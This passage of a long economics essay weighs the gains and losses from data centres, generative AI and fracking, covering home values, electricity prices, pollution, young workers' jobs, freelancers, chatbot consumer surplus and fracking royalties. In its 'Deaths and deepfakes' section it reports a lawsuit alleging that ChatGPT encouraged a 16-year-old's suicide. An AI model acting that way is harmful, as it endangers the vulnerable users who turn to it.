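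According to The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026), another nationwide study put the loss in home values near hyperscale sites at 6.8 percent, fading beyond about 14 kilometres. Larger sites of other kinds had little effect. Noise does not carry 14 kilometres, so if the estimate is right, something else must be lowering prices further out, perhaps new power lines, higher electricity bills or worry about both.

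Not every study finds that data centres lower home prices. *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025), from George Mason University's Schar School, found higher prices nearer to data centres in Northern Virginia. This is a correlation in a very prosperous area, where good roads and jobs may attract data centres and also raise house prices.

House prices can rise across a county and still fall near a data centre. Suppose a data centre raises prices throughout a county by 3 percent, but homes beside it gain 1.8 percentage points less than homes further off. On $400,000 houses, most owners gain $12,000 and the nearest gain $4,800. Liu would record the nearest owners as losing, because she compares them with owners further off, although they are still better off than they would have been without the data centre. If the gap were 6.8 points, they would lose $15,200. Neither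 distance study can distinguish these cases, because a countywide rise affects both groups of homes equally.

### Why one study finds cheaper electricity and another finds dearer

Electricity is expensive partly because of fixed costs, such as existing poles, wires and power stations. A new customer helps pay for these, but a large one may also need more of them.

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, with fixed costs of $600 million and running costs of 4 cents for each kilowatt-hour. The price has to be 10 cents. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. If serving it adds $60 million a year in fixed costs, the average price becomes

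($600 million + $60 million + $480 million) ÷ 12 billion = 9.5 cents

If the data centre adds $240 million in costs, the price is 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. If everyone pays the same rate, the data centre lowers the price for other customers whenever serving it costs less per kilowatt-hour than they already pay.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, June 2026) concludes that data centres have mostly lowered residential electricity prices. The paper compares 48 states from 2015 to 2024, controlling for each state's population, economic output and residential electricity use. To avoid bias from companies' preference for places with cheap power, it predicts data centre growth from the miles of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, because fibre cables tend to follow the highways. A 10 percent increase in data centre capacity lowered residential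 prices by about 0.4 percent. The paper estimates that rates were 6 percent lower by 2024 than they would have been without the growth since 2019, though its separate estimate for those years implies only about 3 percent.

Alvarez and colleagues, by contrast, found that electricity prices rose. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared:

| | Alvarez and colleagues (May 2026 version) | Watten and colleagues |
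|---|---|---|
| Area | Counties | States |
| Period | 1995 to 2020 | 2015 to 2024 |
| Price | Average for all customers | Average for households |
| Held fixed | Nothing about the state, in the main estimate | Region, year, population, output and household use |
| Result | Rise, which disappears within states | Fall |

When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state (the last row), the rise shrank to about a ninth of its size and could have been due to chance. The original rise may therefore arise because some states with large, educated cities, such as California, have expensive power for other reasons. In the newer version, which uses different predictors, the rise appears only in later years.

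The size of the effect on electricity prices is also unclear. The economists' coefficient of 0.009 would mean 0.9 percent on the scale they use for other outcomes. But on that scale, average electricity prices rose only 3.8 percent between 1995 and 2020, when they actually rose more than 50 percent, from about 6.9 to 10.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The numbers make sense if the scale is dollars per kilowatt-hour, in which case the effect would be 0.9 cents, or about 8 percent of the 2020 price.

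The evidence for a fall also has weaknesses. The number of highway miles planned in 1947 never changes, so Watten and colleagues could not also control for each state's permanent features and had to compare states within regions. Texas, California, Florida and New York are each their own region, so they add almost nothing to the comparison. When Watten and colleagues did control for each state's permanent features, without using the highways, the effect was about a tenth as large. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry largely funds.

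Neither study covers costs that reach a whole region. In the grid that serves 65 million people in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, one year's charges for power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres. Their share comes to about $125 for each resident, whether or not there is a data centre nearby. Customers began paying those charges in mid-2025, after the data in both studies end. Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse in this situation, since a shortage of gas turbines and transformers makes new supply expensive. New supply also takes time to build. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, finds more generating capacity after data centres expand in the West, but less in the Northeast.

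Looking only at counties whose utility served a small enough area to isolate the effect, Yue and Zeng found prices about 5 percent higher after a data centre opened. This may be the most relevant figure for a single town, though they regard it as less certain than their other results. It would add $90 a year to a bill of $150 a month.

### Pollution from power stations elsewhere

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that American data centres caused about $25 billion of pollution and climate damage in 2025. He modelled the damage in stages, starting from the capacity of each of about 2,800 facilities:

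1. He multiplied each facility's computing capacity by the extra power it needs for cooling and other equipment, by the 8,760 hours in a year, and by 55 percent, the share of capacity he assumed was in use. The total was about 250 billion kilowatt-hours, between 5 and 6 percent of US generation.
2. He assigned each facility the average emissions of the power stations in its part of the grid.
3. A model of air chemistry and population then gave the extra fine particles in each county and the early deaths they would cause, each valued at about $10 million.
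4. He valued each ton of carbon dioxide at $190 and added the two kinds of damage.

That is nearly 10 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour. A site with 100 megawatts of computers, and cooling that adds 30 percent to their electricity use, would use about 626 million kilowatt-hours and cause about $61 million of damage a year.

The range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time. Valuing carbon dioxide at $50 a ton gives $10 billion, and assuming that facilities run at 75 percent of capacity gives $33 billion. Comparisons with fracking should use the same carbon price for both, and Hausman and Kellogg used $40 a ton. At that price, Muller's total would be about $9 billion, against their $3 billion to $28 billion for the shale boom. At $190 a ton, the shale figures would rise to between $14 billion and $133 billion.

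Data centres in Texas and Virginia account for 30 percent of the damage, but most of the people harmed live elsewhere. About 80 percent is climate damage, which falls on the whole world and mostly on people in the future. The other $5 billion or so comes from air pollution and falls on people downwind of power stations, which may be far from any data centre. Fracking pollutes the air and water near the well, so the families who put up with the trucks also breathe the fumes. Pollution from data centres mostly harms people who don't live near them, so that harm is largely diffuse.

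Sites that generate their own power are the exception. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that a single facility in northern Virginia with its own generators causes $53 million to $99 million a year in health damage. That is at least 30 times Muller's average for air pollution from one data centre. A local non-profit, the Piedmont Environmental Council, paid for the study behind the estimate.

Muller's figures cover everything data centres do, including video streaming, payments and office software as well as AI. He did not subtract the emissions of the less efficient office servers that some of these buildings replaced. But average emissions may understate the effect of a new site. Nuclear plants and wind farms already run whenever they can, so gas and coal usually supply much of any extra demand. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used estimates of that extra pollution and found that growth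 in computing explains about 97 percent of the rise in damage they project from 2024 to 2030, while changes in location explain the other 3 percent. Moving a data centre to another county may spare its neighbours, but it does little to reduce the total damage.

The effects on water are more local. Data centres mostly compete for a water supply, whereas fracking can contaminate it. In their newer version, Alvarez and colleagues find a lasting rise in withdrawals by public water systems in host counties. Ma notes that large sites can use hundreds of thousands to millions of gallons a day for cooling. An American household uses roughly 300 gallons a day, so a million gallons would meet the daily needs of more than 3,000 homes. A review by Virginia's legislature, summarised by The Close, found that water use varies widely with the cooling system and that some sites near homes make persistent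 noise.

### What would residents pay to be rid of one?

No economist appears to have estimated how much residents would pay overall to live with, or without, a data centre. The nearest attempts are surveys. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* asked more than 3,200 American adults to name a price for their support, but hypothetical answers from people across the country are a poor guide to what a family beside a site would accept. In a January 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 39 percent of adults thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4 percent thought they were mostly good, but the poll did not measure these views in dollars.

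The formula that Bartik and colleagues applied to fracking infers the value of amenities from changes in wages, housing costs and population. Putting Bahar and Wright's numbers into it, with the values used for fracking and no change in population, shows how far the data are from supporting an answer:

- May 2026 version: 0.65 × 2.0 − 2.8 = −1.5 percent of wages.
- Revised version: 0.65 × 2 − 0 = +1.3 percent, or +3.3 percent if house prices rose by 5 percent.

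The earlier figures imply that a data centre is a nuisance to residents, while the revised ones imply that people would give up part of their pay to live near one. More likely, prices rose for some other reason, such as owners expecting a developer to buy their land. The earlier figures would also no longer imply a nuisance if the population had grown by about 4 percent.

A usable estimate would need a single study that measures household wages, rents and population where people live rather than where they work. It would also need to use areas smaller than a county, since house prices seem to fall only within a few miles of a site. The value of 0.40 for people's ties to a place would then be wrong, because a family that moves five miles can keep its jobs, schools and friends. The estimate would combine the benefits of better schools or roads paid for by the data centre's taxes with the harm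 from noise, so a town could appear not to mind a site that its nearest residents hated.

As with fracking, residents may not know what they are living beside. Bahar and Wright describe companies that buy land through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and require local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so people may not learn who is building, or what, until the work is finished. House prices from before residents find out cannot reflect the harm.

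## Who has gained and lost from the use of AI itself?

Well over a hundred million Americans have probably gained something from AI, most of them only a little. A much smaller number have lost work to it, most clearly freelancers whose clients can now use a chatbot or an image generator instead. Young people looking for a first job in the occupations most exposed to AI may also have lost out, though economists disagree about how much of the decline in their employment is due to AI. Some users and other people have suffered severe harm, but nobody knows how many. Chatbots became available almost everywhere at once, so researchers compare occupations, age groups and individuals instead of places.

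### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could do.

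Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

or 19 percent. In the data to July 2025 it was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

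Nearly all of the change came from hiring. Young people already in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, but employers hired fewer young people into those jobs. Base pay hardly moved. If AI is the cause, the person it harms is typically a graduate who doesn't get a job offer.

Some details do point to AI. Data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, distinguish occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers lost ground in occupations where users handed tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in handing tasks over was associated with about 10 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25. The association weakened steadily with age, to almost nothing among people over 40.

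But education could explain part of the decline. Exposed jobs mostly employ graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. The higher figure may still be right. Language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's effect.

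Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It has since fallen roughly 18 points on the same measure, to well below its 2018 and 2019 level, so the decline is more than a reversal of the pandemic boom. Still, the earlier swing shows that the gap can move for reasons other than AI.

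A more serious objection is that the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP firms and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. ADP's sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed jobs than the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

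Government employment records fall in between. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out* (Meng and Chen, 2026) summarises a study by Tucker, who found a 12.4 percent decline among exposed workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to interest rates. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that similar groups also fell behind after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. It subtracts the gap between exposed and other workers aged 35 to 44 from the same gap among the young, which removes anything that hurts an exposed industry's workers at every age. Young people starting out in these jobs may simply suffer more whenever employers stop hiring.

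### Users and non-users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they used chatbots instead of ranking occupations. They surveyed 25,000 Danes at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT arrived.

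By December 2024 the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large benefits. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to change the average.

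Employment fell among young Danes in exposed occupations, as it did in the United States. The decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, which counts against AI as the cause. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because AI could also reduce hiring at firms that haven't adopted it. They may stop hiring juniors because they expect better AI or have lost customers to rivals that use it. The Danish data also end in 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

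Broader comparisons also find little effect. *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* covers every wage earner in Finland for two years after ChatGPT's release and finds no statistically significant difference in pay or employment between more and less exposed occupations. In the United States, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

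These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. American workers spent only 4 to 6 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving about 2 percent of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut, employment would have fallen by roughly 2 percent, which is hard to detect in a national survey. Meng and Chen repeated two such comparisons, and in neither could they rule out that all the saved time had become lost jobs. In one, the data were consistent with a loss of up to about 39 hours of employment for every 100 hours of AI use, while workers reported saving about 36.

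### What a score assigned to a job leaves out

Exposure scores are assigned to whole occupations, so they can't show which workers within an occupation have gained or lost from AI. Two bookkeepers have the same score even if one uses AI all day and the other works for a firm that forbids it. The scores that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used for their main results come from OpenAI's GPT-4, which rated how far language models could take over each task in a job. These ratings describe what a model could do, whether or not any employer has used it for that.

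Exposed jobs also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to AI. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 percent of workers are graduates, so researchers are often comparing office workers with people in manual trades, whom interest rates, remote work and recessions affect differently. Economists studying fracking could compare shale counties with very similar neighbours, but there is no group of office workers whom chatbots could not reach to provide a similar comparison for AI.

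Almost everyone is partly exposed to AI, so comparing more and less exposed jobs also misses any national effect, as the fracking comparison did with the price of gas. If AI reduces employment by 8 percent in highly exposed jobs and 3 percent in slightly exposed ones, the comparison shows only the difference of about 5 points.

People who change jobs distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose two groups of occupations would each employ 100 young people, but five who would have become junior programmers take shop jobs instead. Employment is then 95 in the exposed group and 105 in the other, a gap of 9.5 percent, although all 200 have work. If the five had found no work at all, a worse outcome for them, the gap would be only 5 percent, with 95 employed in one group and 100 in the other. Job changes like these may be part of what happened at the ADP firms, where total employment of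 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent while the exposed jobs lost 11 percent.

A score is also a poor guide to who would suffer most from losing a job. Brookings says savings, age and the local job market affect how well people cope. After the recession of 2007–09, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Older workers may be losing jobs to AI as well. According to The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early*, Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College found that people over 55 in exposed occupations now leave work more often than before ChatGPT, and that most of the additional leavers become unemployed rather than retire. The payroll records show no such gap for people over 50, but they cover only people a firm employs and cannot show where the others went.

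### Freelancers, translators and illustrators

Freelance websites provide clearer evidence because jobs are short and clients can change their minds quickly. The sites also keep detailed records of work and pay, as Brookings explains. On one leading site, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Both figures are from Demirci and colleagues, as summarised in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026).

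Freelancers' incomes seem to have fallen by a smaller share than job posts did. Hui and colleagues followed freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance site, and compared those in exposed occupations with those in less affected ones. After image generators arrived, the exposed group took 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. Incomes probably fell less because freelancers can move to other kinds of work when demand for one kind falls.

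Payment records make it less likely that clients just moved their business to another site or a regular agency. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms shifted spending from freelance platforms to AI providers between 2021 and 2025, although its author works at Ramp, which owns the data. The freelance studies also cover a small and unusual part of the labour market in which nobody has a contract to protect them, so an effect there may be weak evidence about salaried staff.

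Translators have faced machine competition for longer. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 US local labour markets after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where people used it more. To test whether the app was the cause, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many people adopt the app but should not otherwise affect translators. The finding concerns an older and weaker technology than chatbots.

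The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study by Qiao and colleagues in which freelance translators completed fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers completed more and earned more. Experienced translators were more likely to leave the site than newer ones, the reverse of the pattern in the payroll data. Web developers could have gained even as coding posts fell if those using ChatGPT finished more of the remaining jobs.

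*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators* compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime-style art, after the launch of an image generator. Comics need characters that look the same from panel to panel, which the generators did badly. Nearly all the artists did not use AI as their main tool, and among them, illustrators' uploads fell significantly compared with comic artists'. Illustrators' work also received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists probably lost some attention too, in which case the comparison understates the harm. Uploads are an imperfect guide to income, though, since many people post for pleasure.

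People report their income directly in surveys, but surveys have no comparison group. About 12 percent of Japanese creative professionals told the Freelance League of Japan that generative AI had reduced their income in the past year, and 2.7 percent had lost more than half of it, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Some clients demanded that creatives use AI and then cut their fees. An artist whose income fell can't know whether AI or a weak market was responsible.

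Some people both gain and lose from AI. The 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* all use AI in their work, but clients can also use it instead of hiring them. AI may leave each freelancer worse off overall, and giving it up could still make things worse, because competing bidders would keep using it.

### Deaths and deepfakes

The most severe harms are the hardest to count. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide, and other families have brought similar cases against chatbot companies. Each case may establish what happened to one person, but it cannot show how often such harm occurs or how many people chatbots have talked out of suicide.

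OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a typical week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure includes distress from any cause, and many of these users would have been in distress without a chatbot.

Even an accurate list of suicides among chatbot users would not show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 1 percent, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. In either case, reporters and lawyers would find many people who had talked to a chatbot before they died.

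Sexual deepfakes, fake images that show real people naked or in sexual acts, are easier to attribute to AI, since the images would not exist without it. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. These reports cover only child sexual abuse and exploitation, so they leave out adult victims. One offender can generate many reports, and a company that starts looking harder will find more. Surveys give a better estimate of the rate because they also count people who were not targeted. About one in 17 young people surveyed in the United States by Thorn, a child-safety group, said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

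Lists of AI incidents provide neither a reliable count nor the denominator needed to calculate a rate. They draw on news reports, which cover a tiny fraction of deepfake victims and repeat the most shocking cases. They also include events that few people would call incidents. In April 2026, for example, the OECD's incident monitor logged a Goldman Sachs research note on job losses under the title *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US* (2026). A rising total could mean more harm, more users, more journalists covering AI or a broader definition of an incident.

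### A price for going without chatbots

Economists have no bills from which to estimate the consumer surplus from chatbots, so they ask users how much money they would need to give them up. In *What is Generative AI Worth*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month in exchange for a single amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

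The share who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve. If 40 percent refuse $50, for example, 40 percent must value a month's access at more than $50. The economists fitted a smooth curve through the seven points and measured the area under it up to $500, which gives the average value per user. They multiplied that by the number of users and by 12 months:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

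Collis used the same formula for 2024, and the total has nearly doubled since.

| | Users, millions | Average value per month | Median value per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82.3 | $98 | – | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 98.8 | $98 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115.3 | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the figure was $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth*. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth came from new users.

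This figure is more than twice the $74 billion a year that Hausman and Kellogg estimated gas buyers gained from fracking, but it rests on much weaker evidence. Gas users showed how much they valued gas by paying real bills and using less when prices rose, whereas nobody in the AI survey had to hand over a password and nobody received any money. The economists acknowledge that hypothetical answers can be biased and that people who take online surveys may be keener on technology than most.

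The total also depends on a small group of users. The median user would give up every AI tool for a month for $11.48. If every user valued the tools that much, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. In the figures that Collis presented, 44 percent of users would have taken $1. But 12 percent of users in March 2026 refused $500, and the economists could only guess at what those people would accept. Counting them at $1,000 each would add about $83 billion a year. If they refused out of habit or on principle and valued the tools at about $10, the total would fall by about $81 billion. So the annual gain could be from about $90 billion to $255 billion, depending on how much those 12 percent value the tools.

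### What people would use instead

Someone who gives up chatbots for a month still has search engines, textbooks, colleagues and friends, so the survey answers should measure how much better AI is than those. That is the right comparison for one person but not for a whole country. A job applicant who gives up AI while the others keep it may send a worse cover letter than theirs, but would not have that disadvantage if nobody had AI. Similarly, experiments on a possible TikTok ban found that people valued the alternative apps much more if everyone left TikTok at once. The survey probably overstates the part of chatbots' value that comes from keeping up with other people.

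Other factors would raise the figure. Users might ask for more than 12 times as much to go without AI for a year as for a month, and many don't think of the AI built into their search engine or bank. The survey also leaves out people under 18 or over 64 and everyone outside the United States.

Browsing records provide a check that does not depend on hypothetical offers. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked home internet use in thousands of American households from 2021 to 2024. They predicted each household's ChatGPT use from its 2021 browsing, because people who choose to use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't. They expected households that had relied on sites ChatGPT could replace to be more likely to adopt it. Adopting ChatGPT raised the share of online time spent on leisure, such as social media and video, by 31 percentage points. Time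 spent on practical tasks such as job hunting, shopping and research did not change.

More total time online would normally mean more time on practical tasks. Because it didn't, the economists infer that households did the same tasks faster, with efficiency rising by 76 to 176 percent. Schubert writes in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* that the assumptions behind that range are open to debate. The records show which sites people visited but not whether they finished their taxes or found a better job, so some households may simply have done less. Younger and richer households adopted ChatGPT sooner, and the gap has, if anything, grown.

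### Time saved at work, and who keeps it

In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time that college-educated professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent and raised the quality by 18 percent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15 percent, with the largest gains among the least experienced. These gains are much larger than the 2 percent of all hours that American workers report saving because both studies covered tasks that suit AI.

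Who gains depends on how workers use the time AI saves. Suh and Oh (2026) found in a representative survey that 52 percent of Korean workers used generative AI at work and that it cut working time by 3.8 percent. Workers who saved more time hardly produced more, because they mostly spent it on leisure at work. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users used the time they saved for other tasks, and their pay did not rise. The Danish gains therefore went to employers, or to their customers if prices fell, while many Korean workers kept theirs as leisure.

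National productivity figures would eventually show the gains that went to employers, but not the Korean workers' lighter workloads. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review of the evidence in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, wrote in March 2026 that revised American figures were beginning to show a gain from AI. But many other things affect national productivity, and there is no country without AI to compare against.

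These gains can't simply be added to the $172 billion. Almost half of the users in the March 2026 survey used AI for work, so the payment they would demand already reflects some of the time AI saves them there. The employers' share is separate, and nobody has measured it well.

### One lost job against many small gains

To compare users' gains from AI with the loss of a worker it displaced, we need to know how large that loss is. Economists have no long-run estimate for AI, so the best available figure comes from earlier technologies. Fortune reports that Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels of Goldman Sachs used four decades of data on American workers and found that the real earnings of people who lost jobs to technology grew by nearly 10 percentage points less over the following ten years.

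For a worker on $60,000 a year, that means earning about $6,000 less by the tenth year. If the gap grows by $600 each year, the losses add up to $33,000 over the ten years. If the whole gap opens in the first year and never closes, they add up to $60,000. The average AI user gains $124.50 a month, or about $1,494 a year, and the median user gains about $138 a year.

| How the earnings gap develops | Loss over ten years | Average users whose gain for one year equals it | Median users whose gain for one year equals it |
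|---|---|---|---|
| Builds up evenly | $33,000 | 22 | 240 |
| Opens at once | $60,000 | 40 | 436 |

With the smaller loss, AI would have to displace about 5.2 million American workers a year to cancel out the $172 billion. If every user valued AI as little as the median user does, about 480,000 would be enough. Both figures come from counting the survey answers as cash, and the result depends more on which valuation is used than on anything about the displaced worker.

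The calculation leaves out employers' gains and everyone outside the United States. It also counts only pay, although the Goldman Sachs economists found that displaced workers also bought homes later and were less likely to marry, according to the OECD monitor's summary. A 23-year-old whom nobody hired has no previous salary to compare with, so the method records no loss for the group in which the payroll data show the largest change.

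## Have the losers been compensated?

Mostly they have not, although large sums have been paid. Private owners of American oil and gas rights received $177 billion between 2010 and 2014, and Pennsylvania has collected more than $3 billion in fees from drillers since 2012. Neither payment depends on how close the recipient lives to a well, or on what the drilling did to them. The potential compensation test can be met regardless of who received this money, because it requires only that the winners could have paid the losers.

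### Royalties go to whoever owns the minerals

The United States is unusual in that private individuals own most of the underground minerals, according to Choices, a magazine of agricultural economics. The person who owns the minerals, and so collects the royalties, may not own the land above them, an arrangement lawyers call a split estate. Some families sold their land generations ago and kept the minerals. In the West, the federal government gave settlers land under the later homestead laws but kept the minerals.

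In *Does Resource Ownership Matter?*, Brown, Fitzgerald and Weber (2019) matched 2.2 million private leases to the owners' addresses to trace the royalties. On average, residents held only 24 percent of the rights to the oil and gas under their own county, and people elsewhere or governments held the rest. A few places received most of the money. Between 2010 and 2014, residents' royalties rose by an average of $36 per person each year, but by only $1 in the median county and by $159 or more in the top 5 percent of counties. These figures exclude four Texas counties where royalties rose by at least $10,000 per person in a single year.

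Some of this money reached people who owned no minerals. Drilling raises local incomes as well as royalties, so to isolate the effect of royalties, the three economists predicted each county's royalties from the previous year's royalties and the national change in energy prices and output, which no landowner controls. Each extra dollar of royalties raised total income in the county by $1.49. Of the extra 49 cents, 38 were wages, mostly because owners spent their cheques in local shops and restaurants. Households reporting more than $200,000 a year gained most.

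Local ownership therefore made a large difference to whether a county profited from drilling. By 2014, income per head was $1,792 higher in counties where output had grown than in those where it had not, and $1,259 of that came from royalties and the spending they led to. A county whose residents owned all the minerals kept 28 cents more of every dollar of production than one whose residents owned none, though both had the same truck traffic.

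Most people in a drilling county own no mineral rights. Even among farm operators in producing counties, only 11.4 percent owned oil and gas rights in 2014, according to government figures in Western Livestock Journal's *Mineral rights ownership varies among farm operators across states* (2018). *Economic Impacts of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* (Krupnick and Echarte, 2017) reviewed about 30 studies and found few that examined who gained and who lost.

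House prices suggest how much homeowners without mineral rights lose. *Valuation of the External Costs of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* (Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang, 2019) used the homestead laws to identify houses in western Colorado that certainly came without mineral rights. The prices of these houses fell by about 35 percent when companies drilled within a mile, or $87,500 on a $250,000 house. Muehlenbachs and colleagues found a small gain for Pennsylvania houses on piped water, where lease payments could offset the nuisance. The two results are not directly comparable, since the Colorado houses had about 16 new wells within a mile on average. But they suggest that royalties hide much of the harm in studies that cannot separate homeowners with mineral rights from those without.

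A royalty pays for the gas, and its size depends on the lease and the well. Brown, Fitzgerald and Weber (2016) estimated in *Capturing rents from natural resource abundance* that private royalties in the six largest shale regions came to $39 billion in 2014. An owner in Florida receives the same share as one who lives beside the well.

### Pennsylvania's fee goes to governments

Pennsylvania has charged companies a yearly fee for each shale well since 2012. The fee is highest in a well's first year and rises with the price of gas. For 2025 it raised $243.9 million, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Announces $243.8 Million in Natural Gas Impact Fees for Pennsylvania Communities* (2026). The state divided the money as follows:

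- $133.8 million went to the counties and municipalities where companies drill.
- $89.2 million went to a statewide fund for environmental projects and infrastructure.
- $20.9 million went to state agencies.

None of the money went directly to households. A resurfaced road helps the people who put up with the trucks, but it does nothing for a family whose water was contaminated or whose baby was born underweight. A county also receives its share whether its wells are near houses or in empty forest.

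Local governments have not found the money easy to spend. *Compensating communities for industrial disamenities* (Harleman, 2023) compares places on either side of the Pennsylvania-Ohio border. Pennsylvania gives schools no share and requires municipalities to spend theirs on dealing with the industry's effects. Ohio gives money to both schools and municipalities, without such conditions. Municipalities in both states saved most of what they received, while Ohio's schools used theirs to borrow more and build. Harleman concludes that residents probably wanted better schools more than the repairs that Pennsylvania's rules allowed. Saving can also be sensible when the income may vanish the next time drilling falls. Pennsylvania's receipts had been about $79 million lower the year before.

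States have a reason to keep such charges low, because a company can drill in a neighbouring state instead. According to *When Externalities are Taxed* (2016), states were slow to tax drilling for the harm it causes because they feared losing investment.

### What it would have cost to pay the families

The winners could easily have afforded to pay the families near wells. One percent of the $48 billion yearly gain that Hausman and Kellogg estimated is $480 million. Divided by the yearly births near fracking sites, as EPIC, the energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, estimated them, that comes to

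$480 million ÷ 29,000 = about $16,600 for each birth within 1 km

$480 million ÷ 95,500 = about $5,000 for each birth within 3 km

A levy of 2.3 cents per thousand cubic feet of gas would have raised the $480 million, and fracking had lowered the price of that much gas by $3.45. A household that burns 60 thousand cubic feet a year would have paid about $1.40 a year. Pennsylvania's fee alone raised half of the $480 million in 2025, so one state already had a system for collecting the money.

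Whether $16,600 is enough depends on the family. If the Pennsylvania rates hold nationally, drilling adds about 460 low-weight births a year within 1 km of a well. The scheme would therefore spend about $1 million for each of these births, but because nobody can tell which ones they are, each affected family would receive the same $16,600 as its neighbours. That could be far too little for a child with lasting health problems. The sum also leaves out older people, homeowners and anyone else harmed.

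### Proving it in court

A family that thinks a well has harmed it can sue, but a civil court generally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. At the Pennsylvania rates, 65 of every 81 low-weight babies born within 1 km of a well would have been small anyway, so the chance that drilling caused any one case is about 20 percent. For the 2.5 percent rise in deaths among older people, the chance that drilling caused any one death is about 1 in 40. A typical victim could meet the court's standard on statistics alone only if drilling more than doubled the risk. Drilling may therefore have harmed hundreds of people without any of them being able to win a case this way.

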